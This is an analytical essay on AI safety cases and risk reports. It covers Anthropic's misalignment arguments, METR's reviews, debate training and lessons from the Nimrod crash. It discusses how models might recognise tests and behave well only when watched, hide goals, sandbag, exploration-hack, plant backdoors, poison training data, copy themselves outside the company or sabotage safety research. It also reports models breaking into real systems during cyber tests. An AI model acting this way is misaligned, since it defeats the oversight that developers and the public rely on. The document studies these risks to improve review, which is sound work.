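*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that developers keep a current record of the assumptions behind an approval. A material change to any of them would automatically flag or downgrade the approval until someone had reviewed the change. Deciding what counts as material is the hard part, because AI systems receive updates far more often than most regulated products do, and a system's behaviour may shift too gradually for any single update to stand out.

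An AI agent can change even without an update, because it stores information between sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends checking new information before it enters an agent's long-term memory, and saving earlier states so that the developer can restore one. It also recommends monitoring for drift independently of the agent's reports, which is sensible because whatever altered the agent's behaviour may have altered its reports too.

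### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues accuse AI researchers of skipping the established method, which begins with identifying hazards. Engineers track in a hazard log what they have done about each one. They try to eliminate the hazard, and if they cannot, they make it less likely or less severe. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case draws on these records from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

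One of their complaints is about the notation in the cyber template, where the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The missing argument was important because when Barrett and colleagues supplied one, with time limits for each step, it became clear how hard it would be to have confidence in the company's response.

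Feakins and colleagues work through an example safety case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while concealing different goals. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

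They also sketch how a developer might reduce the weapons risk. The model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner then considers the remaining risks, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

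This approach makes the developer consider changing the training data, an option it might never examine if it began the safety case with a finished model. However, the example is weak as a safety case because its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model, and it covers only two of many possible hazards. The part on deceptive alignment is the hardest to support, because a model that had learned to hide its goals could pass the same tests.

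AI researchers can answer some of the criticism. Goemans and colleagues suggested using STPA and a similar method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), to check that a developer has covered the major risks. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues modelled their steps on FMEA. Both papers include some of this analysis, though they leave most of it undone.

They can also point out that an engineer can explain why a stronger fan blade is more likely to survive a bird strike, while nobody can explain with similar confidence how a change in training will affect a model's goals. Even a developer that documents every decision therefore has to rely heavily on testing the trained model. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this argument, and expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

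The British standard of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable fits badly too. It lets a risk owner stop when the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the possible harm is human extinction, hardly any cost is grossly disproportionate, so the standard gives little help in deciding when to stop. But a hazard log and a named risk owner require no scientific advance, and a developer could have both in place before it trains its next model.

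## Arguing for safety when a model's goals cannot be verified

The hardest hazard for an AI developer to address is that its model may be hiding goals nobody intended. Once the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause harm, it needs evidence about the model's goals, and most of that evidence comes from how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes an unusually detailed argument of this kind. METR agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low, but thought the argument fell well short of ruling out misalignment.

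### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose testers give a model n tasks in which it could misbehave, and it behaves well every time. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By the usual standard, the testers can rule out any rate that would make their record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves:

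(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in no more than about 0.1% of such tasks. A model that handles ten million of these tasks a day could still misbehave 10,000 times a day without exceeding that limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require three million clean trials. And if the 3,000 tasks are variations on 30 scenarios, the testers may have closer to 30 independent trials.

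The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which isn't true if the model can tell the two apart. In the worst case, a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so the testers learn only from the tests it mistakes for real use. If those make up a fraction q of the n tests, the limit rises to 3/(n × q).

| Share of 3,000 tests that the model takes for real use | Tests that count | Highest rate of misbehaviour in real use that a clean record allows |
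|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 300 | 1% |
| 1% | 30 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

Running more tests doesn't help if the model recognises every one. The testers also don't know q, and a model with the goal of passing would have no reason to reveal it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to make its tests harder to recognise. It improved its setup until models could no longer reliably tell records of real use from records of the same kinds of task run inside the setup. But when prompted to try, models could still reliably tell AISI's alignment tests from ordinary harmless use, because the tasks themselves were recognisable. This may be difficult to fix, because a test for sabotage has to give the model an opportunity for sabotage, and ordinary work seldom does. AISI found no sabotage of research in these tests, which is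 mildly good news, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so otherwise.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had a related worry that a deceptive, misaligned model might have produced all the same results as those in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4. The writer strongly doubted that Opus 4 was such a model, but based very little of that doubt on the document's evidence.

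Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model could recognise the test and pass it too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful hidden goals, and that a well-aligned model passes the tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 5% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of hidden goals to 0.6%. If a misaligned model would recognise the tests and pass 95% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to 9.6%.

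### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic first tried to write out a full argument about misalignment in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, using evidence up to 20 August 2025. Bowman and colleagues relied mainly on two judgements, each held with moderate confidence: that the model had no consistent, dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. The second judgement supports the first, because a clean record is weaker evidence about a model's goals if the model is good at hiding what it does.

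The pilot also set a precedent for outside scrutiny. Anthropic (2025) showed METR and an internal stress-testing team the passages it had redacted and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) also read a draft of the internal review, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. It agreed that the risk was low, citing the models' limited capabilities, but disagreed with Anthropic about whether "instinctual" misaligned reasoning could have gone undetected. "Instinctual" presumably means too brief or habitual for the model to write down.

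METR's later reviews followed much the same pattern. In March 2026, its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment (METR, 2026).

In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and thought it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. According to a summary by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, Anthropic argued that its tests would probably have caught coherent misalignment in the model. Anthropic also relied on the good record of its earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls that argument weak and reports that Anthropic admitted this. A much more capable model can do things its predecessors could not, and their record does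 not cover how it will behave in those cases.

### Eight pathways and eight claims

The misalignment argument in the August report mainly concerns Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. Mowshowitz quotes the report's definition of misalignment, which applies to a model's internal computations rather than its visible behavior. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. The computation need not be observable, and honest mistakes don't count.

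Anthropic considers eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. A model could hold back its effort on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could hide backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

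Anthropic then classifies misalignment by whether it is known and how widely it appears. Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and unknown otherwise. It is pervasive if it appears across a wide range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if its triggers are narrow enough for testers to miss. For example, a model that fudged results in every kind of work would have pervasive misalignment, while one that fudged them only in research on monitoring other models would have context-dependent misalignment. The argument rests on eight claims, simplified here.

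| Anthropic's claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, models are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far looks like an effort to do well at the task |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models and with deliberately flawed training; the way Anthropic trained these models; alignment tests |
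| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the same evidence; a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably need many attempts, and staff would catch at least one |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Not much; Anthropic relies mainly on this misalignment being very unlikely |
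| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | The eight pathways are the plausible ones that Anthropic could think of |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | It is hard to plant unnoticed, and few people would want a catastrophe |

Claims 2 to 6 fit into a formula. Anthropic divides the risk among known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment, and for each of these:

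risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Known misalignment certainly occurs, so Anthropic has to argue that it causes little harm and that people would stop most of that harm. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies almost entirely on the low chance that it occurs. Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure its terms. It is still useful for showing where each claim fits and how the total changes if a claim is false.

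### How much rests on Claim 1

Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control it. Claim 1 is that models probably lack these capabilities in any strong form. This claim doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects most of the numbers that go into it.

One line of evidence for Claim 3 is that Anthropic never saw severe misalignment in its earlier models, but this counts only if the company would have noticed it. The alignment tests have the same weakness. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately flawed training produced badly misaligned models whose misbehaviour was easy to spot, but a model that was good at hiding its misalignment might have been harder to catch. At least three of the four lines of evidence for Claim 3 therefore assume that models cannot hide misalignment well, so they are much less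 independent than they look.

Claim 5 depends on Claim 1 in a different way. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic has a 10% chance of catching any one sabotage attempt. If the attempts are independent, a clumsy model that needs 30 of them has a 96% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9^30). A model that can work out which single attempt will succeed has at most a 10% chance of being caught, and probably less, because it can also choose the attempt staff are least likely to see.

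The next table puts invented numbers into the formula. The three percentages are the chance that the misalignment occurs, the chance that it leads to a catastrophe if nobody intervenes, and the chance that nobody intervenes in time. Only the first and third change when Claim 1 fails.

| Kind of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | Catastrophes per 100,000 cases | If Claim 1 is false | Catastrophes per 100,000 cases |
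|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.01% × 10% | 1 | 100% × 0.01% × 50% | 5 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1% × 1% × 40% | 4 | 10% × 1% × 90% | 90 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% × 0.1% × 10% | 1 | 20% × 0.1% × 50% | 10 |
| Total | | 6 | | 105 |

The risk is more than 17 times higher if Claim 1 is false, even though the model is no more destructive. Most of the increase comes from unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic could rate such misalignment as very unlikely only because it expected that it would have noticed it.

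Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities "unlikely", which could easily mean a 20% chance. The overall risk would then be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 105, or about 26 in 100,000. Roughly four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. With numbers like these, Anthropic would gain more by becoming more certain of Claim 1 than by improving the arguments that assume it.

The evidence for Claim 1 is partly circular because it also comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately underperform on tests for those capabilities. Mowshowitz raises this objection but still thinks the claim is probably true for now. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

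Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also accepts that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1. Mowshowitz complains that in several places the company concedes such an objection without changing its conclusion.

### Misalignment that waits for the right moment

Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment, with good reason, since testers are more likely to miss it. But Mowshowitz points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model might misbehave across a huge range of real work while looking narrowly misaligned, or not misaligned at all, to its testers. The 3/n formula handles this case worst, and Anthropic's arguments about the case are among its weakest.

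A model might also start to misbehave once it has enough power to gain a lot by doing so. Mowshowitz expects some models to become able to carry out a harmful strategy well before they think it worth the risk, so a long record of good behavior could end abruptly. Anthropic partly concedes this too, since the limitations it lists include sudden changes in capabilities and propensities as models grow.

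A model's goals may also change after testing. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this will become more likely as companies give AI agents persistent memory and access to more of the company's information. One agent could then pass bad habits or goals to others without any new training. Redwood found that Anthropic's report on Mythos was the only company risk report to discuss this risk explicitly.

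Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, but ruling out eight pathways gives little evidence about a ninth, and Anthropic prepared its defences with these eight in mind. Mowshowitz suggests that the eight would be better evidence if they were a "held out test set", meaning dangers that Anthropic hadn't specifically planned for. If Anthropic's general safeguards stopped those too, it would have some reason to expect them to stop a danger nobody had listed. A company could test this by asking outsiders to invent new pathways and not showing those pathways to the people who design the safeguards.

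The definition may also be too narrow. It excludes honest mistakes, and the pathways focus on deliberate harm. But an AI agent that carelessly launches copies of itself, or damages a training run while pursuing some other aim, could do much the same harm. Focusing on deliberate harm makes the analysis more manageable, but a developer still needs a separate safety argument about carelessness.

### From "very low" to "low"

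Anthropic thought its arguments alone would probably still support a rating of "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing the recent incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

This was a sensible response, because those incidents weaken the assumption that Anthropic would notice if something were wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company did not find one January 2026 incident until August. The August risk report also rated the expected harm from known misalignment as low before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident that AISI reported in its testing of Mythos 5.

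The higher rating was hard to avoid in any case, because Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low" and, as Mowshowitz notes, the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. It is only limited comfort that a saboteur wouldn't want a catastrophe, since someone might plant a flaw for a modest purpose, such as favouring a product, and cause something much worse by accident.

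Anthropic gives no figure for either "very low" or "low", so outsiders can't tell whether it thinks the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium". The report left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected Anthropic's best arguments to be stronger.

### METR's review in October

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

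These judgements are consistent, because someone can be fairly sure that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe while having little idea of its goals. But METR had in effect gone back to an inability argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's own case also depends largely on inability, because Claim 1 is about what models cannot do.

METR (2026) also could not establish an upper limit on those capabilities when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR concluded, based partly on the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several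 weeks.

Those weaknesses would also hinder a long secret plan. But sabotage may take less skill than running a research project, since a single well-placed change to the code might be enough. Because Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, METR's main reason for reassurance may not apply to the next set of models.

The October review was also less thorough than the 2025 one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight", while METR's 2025 reviewers had questioned employees directly. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and its conclusions stayed the same. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report, METR thought the company's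 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore probably have been more reassured than METR was.

### Training models to argue with each other

Some researchers hope to make a safety case that doesn't depend on detecting the model's misbehavior in tests. In 2025 Buhl and three colleagues at AISI outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research by reporting false results.

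In debate, one copy of a model answers a question and another copy looks for flaws in the answer. They argue back and forth, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the copy that won. The judge may not be able to find a mistake in a long piece of research, but may recognise it once someone points it out. If a false claim usually loses because an equally capable opponent exposes it, the model learns that honest answers earn more reward.

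The sketch rests on four claims: (1) the agent has become good at debate; (2) being good at debate means it is mostly honest; (3) it stays honest during use because the company keeps training it by debate on its real work; and (4) the company uses it only where a few dishonest answers would do little harm.

This approach is promising because training continues during real use. A model that behaves well only in tests has to distinguish them from real use, but here real use is also part of the training. If the model starts giving false answers in real use, it loses debates, and training should correct it.

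None of the four claims is secure yet. A model might avoid trying a better behaviour in order to preserve a bad one, leaving training nothing better to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The debate can also go wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and its opponent can't find the false step. The opponent can say that the conclusion looks wrong, but a judge who checks one step at random has a 99% chance of missing the error. Some theoretical work suggests ways round this in idealised settings, but nobody has shown that they work for real research questions. Training could also teach a model to exploit human judges' biases.

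The limit to low-stakes work matters most for catastrophic risk. A developer can probably tolerate an agent that gives dishonest answers 1% of the time if each answer affects one small experiment and other people repeat the important experiments. But even one dishonest answer would be too many if it let the model copy itself to an outside computer, because the correction would come after the harm. The developer would still need restrictions to keep the agent away from decisions like that.

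### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is computing, which would be a more direct way to check its goals. Researchers have already used it to show that at least one set of test results was misleading. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the misbehaviour rate fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

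A model represents ideas as patterns of numbers. Researchers can sometimes find the pattern for a particular idea by comparing the model's internal activity when the idea is present and when it is absent. Anthropic's researchers found such a pattern for "this is a test", and when they subtracted it while the model worked, the model's rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

That is more informative than a score of zero, but the rate in ordinary use may not be 8%. If the subtraction stopped the model from recognising only half of the tests, and the model behaved perfectly in the half it still recognised, the true rate would be 16%. The subtraction might also have made the model behave oddly in other ways, in which case 8% could be too high. To use the figure in a safety case, a developer would have to show that the subtraction removed the model's awareness of tests and little else, and nobody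 has a reliable way to show this.

Researchers can also check their methods on a model they have deliberately given a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it, then asked four teams who knew nothing about this to work out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability, searches of the training data and carefully chosen questions. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

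This is some of the better evidence that an audit can find a hidden goal, and it suggests that outside reviewers need access to more than the finished product. But the researchers had planted one goal in a fairly weak model, and it had left traces in the training data. A goal that emerged by accident might leave none. The teams also knew they were in an exercise and had good reason to suspect a hidden goal. A company auditing its own model doesn't know whether there is one to find, so if it finds nothing, it has to decide whether to conclude that the model has none or keep looking.

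## Reviewing a safety case and recognising false confidence

A company that writes a safety case usually believes it, and a well-organised document tends to persuade readers too, so a reviewer has to find out whether that confidence is justified. Engineers learned how badly a safety case can mislead when a British military aircraft caught fire in 2006, and some of the mistakes behind that accident are easy to repeat with AI.

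### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft dating from the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

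The Nimrod's safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, describes how it was produced. The Ministry of Defence gave the work to the original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230.

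Existing science was enough to find that risk. Design changes over the years had left fuel close to very hot pipes, and leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had become so familiar that they no longer alarmed anyone. The safety case was the best opportunity to notice the problem, but the people who wrote it assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. The documents were long and obscure, often so that consultants could justify their invoices, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The faults of reasoning were worse. Authors described the aircraft as designed and ignored how it had aged in service. They argued that it was safe instead of asking why it might not be, and auditors checked whether they had followed the process but not whether the argument was good.

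Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that the task is to manage risk and not to assume safety, and he wanted them short and easy to understand. He also recommended that the armed services or their regulator write them rather than industry, with a major role for front-line crews.

That last recommendation is awkward for AI because the developer is the manufacturer and writes its own safety case. This is probably unavoidable for now, since hardly anyone else knows enough about the model. But the crews who should have helped with the Nimrod's safety case had their own lives at stake, whereas most of the people at risk from an AI model don't work for its developer. The developer therefore lacks the crews' incentive to get the safety case right, so outside review matters more than it did for the Nimrod.

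### Confirmation bias, and the record in other industries

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that people who set out to prove a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, noticing the evidence for safety and explaining away the rest. Traditional hazard analysis avoids some of this bias because the engineer's job is to work out how the system could hurt someone. Leveson recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and gain confidence in its safety only if they try hard and fail.

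The railways had similar problems. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha inquiry helped establish safety cases in British law, later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Haddon-Cave recounts that a senior railway inspector told Cullen that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom checked what happened in practice or whether the safety case itself was adequate.

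Inquiries like these are a biased sample because they are held only after accidents. Broader studies are scarce, and the offshore regulator was evaluating its own rules when it reached a favourable conclusion in 1995.

This is largely because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has a major disaster every 20 years on average, adopts safety cases, and then goes 20 years without one. Even if safety cases made no difference, there would be a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of this happening. It would take 60 years without a disaster to bring that chance below the usual 5% standard, and by then most of the equipment would have changed too. The data therefore can't prove whether safety cases work.

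### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI companies should put most of their effort into risk reports instead of safety cases. The report he describes in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* would gather all the significant evidence about a company's current and near-future risk, whether reassuring or worrying. It would cover broken commitments, security incidents, misbehaviour by models, employees' own views of the danger, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. It would not need to state an overall level of risk.

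Greenblatt's main reason, which Leveson also gives, is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. He expects the pressure to be worse in AI because a company that failed to make a good safety case would very probably publish a bad one rather than stop. He also points out that experts disagree widely about the risks, so evidence they can all use is worth more than one company's argument.

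He raises a serious objection to his own proposal. A safety case has to show that the developer's model is safe, so if the evidence is thin, the case fails and the developer seems to have a reason to stop. In a risk report, thin evidence of danger may look like good news and a reason to carry on, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them.

Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he doubts that demanding safety cases would put it on them in practice, because he doesn't expect the criticism "that safety case was poorly done" to provoke strong action. As a compromise, a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and announce when it can no longer make a convincing one.

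One reader replied that changing the name would not make authors much more willing to write about extreme dangers. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. The company now publishes risk reports, and its policy requires it to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but the misalignment argument in its August report is still effectively a safety case, with eight claims supporting the conclusion that the risk is "low". However, Anthropic has also disclosed embarrassing incidents, such as the missing filters on contractors' chats, that it would have had little reason to mention if it were only arguing for safety. Williams and Freund think publishing them makes the company more transparent, though the reports still rely largely on what it chooses to say about itself.

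### Is engineering the right comparison?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has a deeper objection. Safety engineering mostly deals with complicated machines made of parts that engineers understand, whereas an AI system is a fairly simple arrangement around one part that nobody understands. The danger may also come from an adversary, either a person misusing the model or the model itself. Unlike a mechanical part, a model could deliberately pass a safety test so that it can cause harm later.

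An adversary changes the risk calculation as well as the methods. If a building has 1,000 doors, each with a 0.1% chance of being unlocked, someone who tries one door at random has a 0.1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries them all has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000). A safety case that treats failures as random accidents would report 0.1% when the relevant figure is 63%. Researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to adversaries, but Shlegeris considers that work experimental.

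Defenders of safety cases answer that this is a reason to demand them. If nobody can yet rule out that a model is an adversary, a developer that tries to write a proper safety case will fail, and both it and the public will learn something important. Shlegeris has accepted that he had assumed a safety case must treat the AI as an adversary, and has agreed that in theory a good enough case would not need to.

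The defenders' best point is that writing down every step of an argument exposes its gaps. Joshua Clymer, who has written several AI safety case papers, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers. He says the exercise led him to worry about faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. In the cyber case, one of the weakest claims looked reasonable until Barrett and colleagues filled in the missing steps.

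But someone outside the original team did that work. Although writing an argument down makes its gaps easier to find, the people who wrote it are still the least likely to look for them.

### How to review a case

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the fullest published example of a reviewer's work. Reviewers can follow much the same procedure for other safety cases and for risk reports that argue for a conclusion.

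A reviewer can start by looking for defeaters, which are ways each claim could be false even if all the evidence offered for it were true. For example, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks was a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two were almost unrelated. Anthropic also thought a scheming model would gain little by hiding its general abilities, since it would get fewer responsibilities. METR suggested that the model might hide them to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

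METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical by whether it was likely to change the report's main conclusion. Grading guards against the Nimrod fault of treating every hazard alike. Without it, readers of a review with 30 complaints have to guess whether any of them matters.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second found half of the flaws the first one found, so her 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for anybody to spot, and reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same ones.

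Next, the reviewer should ask what evidence would have changed the conclusion. METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which of its evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have overturned the claim. If the developer would have reached the same conclusion whatever a test had shown, that test does not support the conclusion. The simplest remedy is for the developer to write down, before running a test, what result would make it withdraw the claim.

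Shared assumptions are harder to see, because authors rarely mention what they take for granted. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It then followed up on some of the answers, asking among other things how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Once the assumptions are listed, a reviewer can remove one at a time and see how many claims are still supported. In Anthropic's August argument, most of the other claims depend on the claim that models cannot hide what they are doing.

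The reviewer should also compare the public version of the document with the private one and check whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind. A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving out the private evidence was appropriate. Differences in wording also matter, as the public and private versions of Anthropic's August estimate of its research speedup showed.

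Last, the reviewer needs to check that the case describes the system people are using. In the pilot, Anthropic claimed that its argument also covered Opus 4.1, a later model. METR agreed, but only after seeing private details of how the two models differed. Examining the running system is even more useful. A reviewer who had read everything Anthropic wrote about its biological weapons filters would have found a sensible design but not learned that the filters were off for contractors. A reviewer who asked for a sample of blocked requests from every platform might have noticed that one platform had none.

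### The rules for outside review

Anthropic has written down more about outside review than most AI companies have. Its policy requires a full outside review when a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a report meets that definition, although at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object.

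Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company alongside its board, request a review. The Trust has to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

It is unclear whether the main rule now applies. Anthropic has determined that it met the research threshold, but it did not consider its newest model to have crossed the line. However, the policy separately lists outside review of risk reports as something Anthropic will do once it meets the threshold, so the natural reading is that the next report needs outside review.

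The terms for a full review are fairly good. Reviewers must understand how tests can mislead and must have reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They see everything in the report except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

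Under the policy, reviewers also assess how much Anthropic has redacted, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted material is relevant to the reviewers' disagreements. METR applied the same four tests to the pilot report and thought the redactions reasonable. Each redaction was marked where it occurred, so readers could at least see where text was missing.

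The weak point of this review is its timing. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to its board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved the report and the models are in use. Because reports come out every three to six months and cover models up to a cut-off date, a model released just after one cut-off could be in use for about seven months before outsiders comment on it. Anthropic has to publish its own analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but does not promise this.

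The policy also calls for a yearly outside check that Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The check will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and Haddon-Cave criticised military audits for almost exactly this. It is harmless alongside a substantive review but would be a poor substitute for one.

### METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

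METR found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It also thought several of the smaller claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That was reasonable evidence for METR to use, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's review of the February report on automated research also relied heavily on evidence that arrived after release. In both cases the reviewers agreed with the company, but they would have had less reason to if they had needed to decide before release. A few weeks of ordinary use is also weak evidence about a model that might wait for a good opportunity.

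METR reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report and the 3 March version, which Anthropic had revised. It published both reviews and recommended that readers use the earlier one. METR (2026) did the same in May with the report on automated research. The corrected version shows how well Anthropic reasons with METR's help. The earlier review is still useful after Anthropic has corrected its mistakes, because the public also needs to know how well the company reasons alone, as it does for most of its decisions.

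In the pilot, an earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in response. The revisions improved the report, but without a footnote readers would not have known how many problems the first draft had.

### Four companies at once

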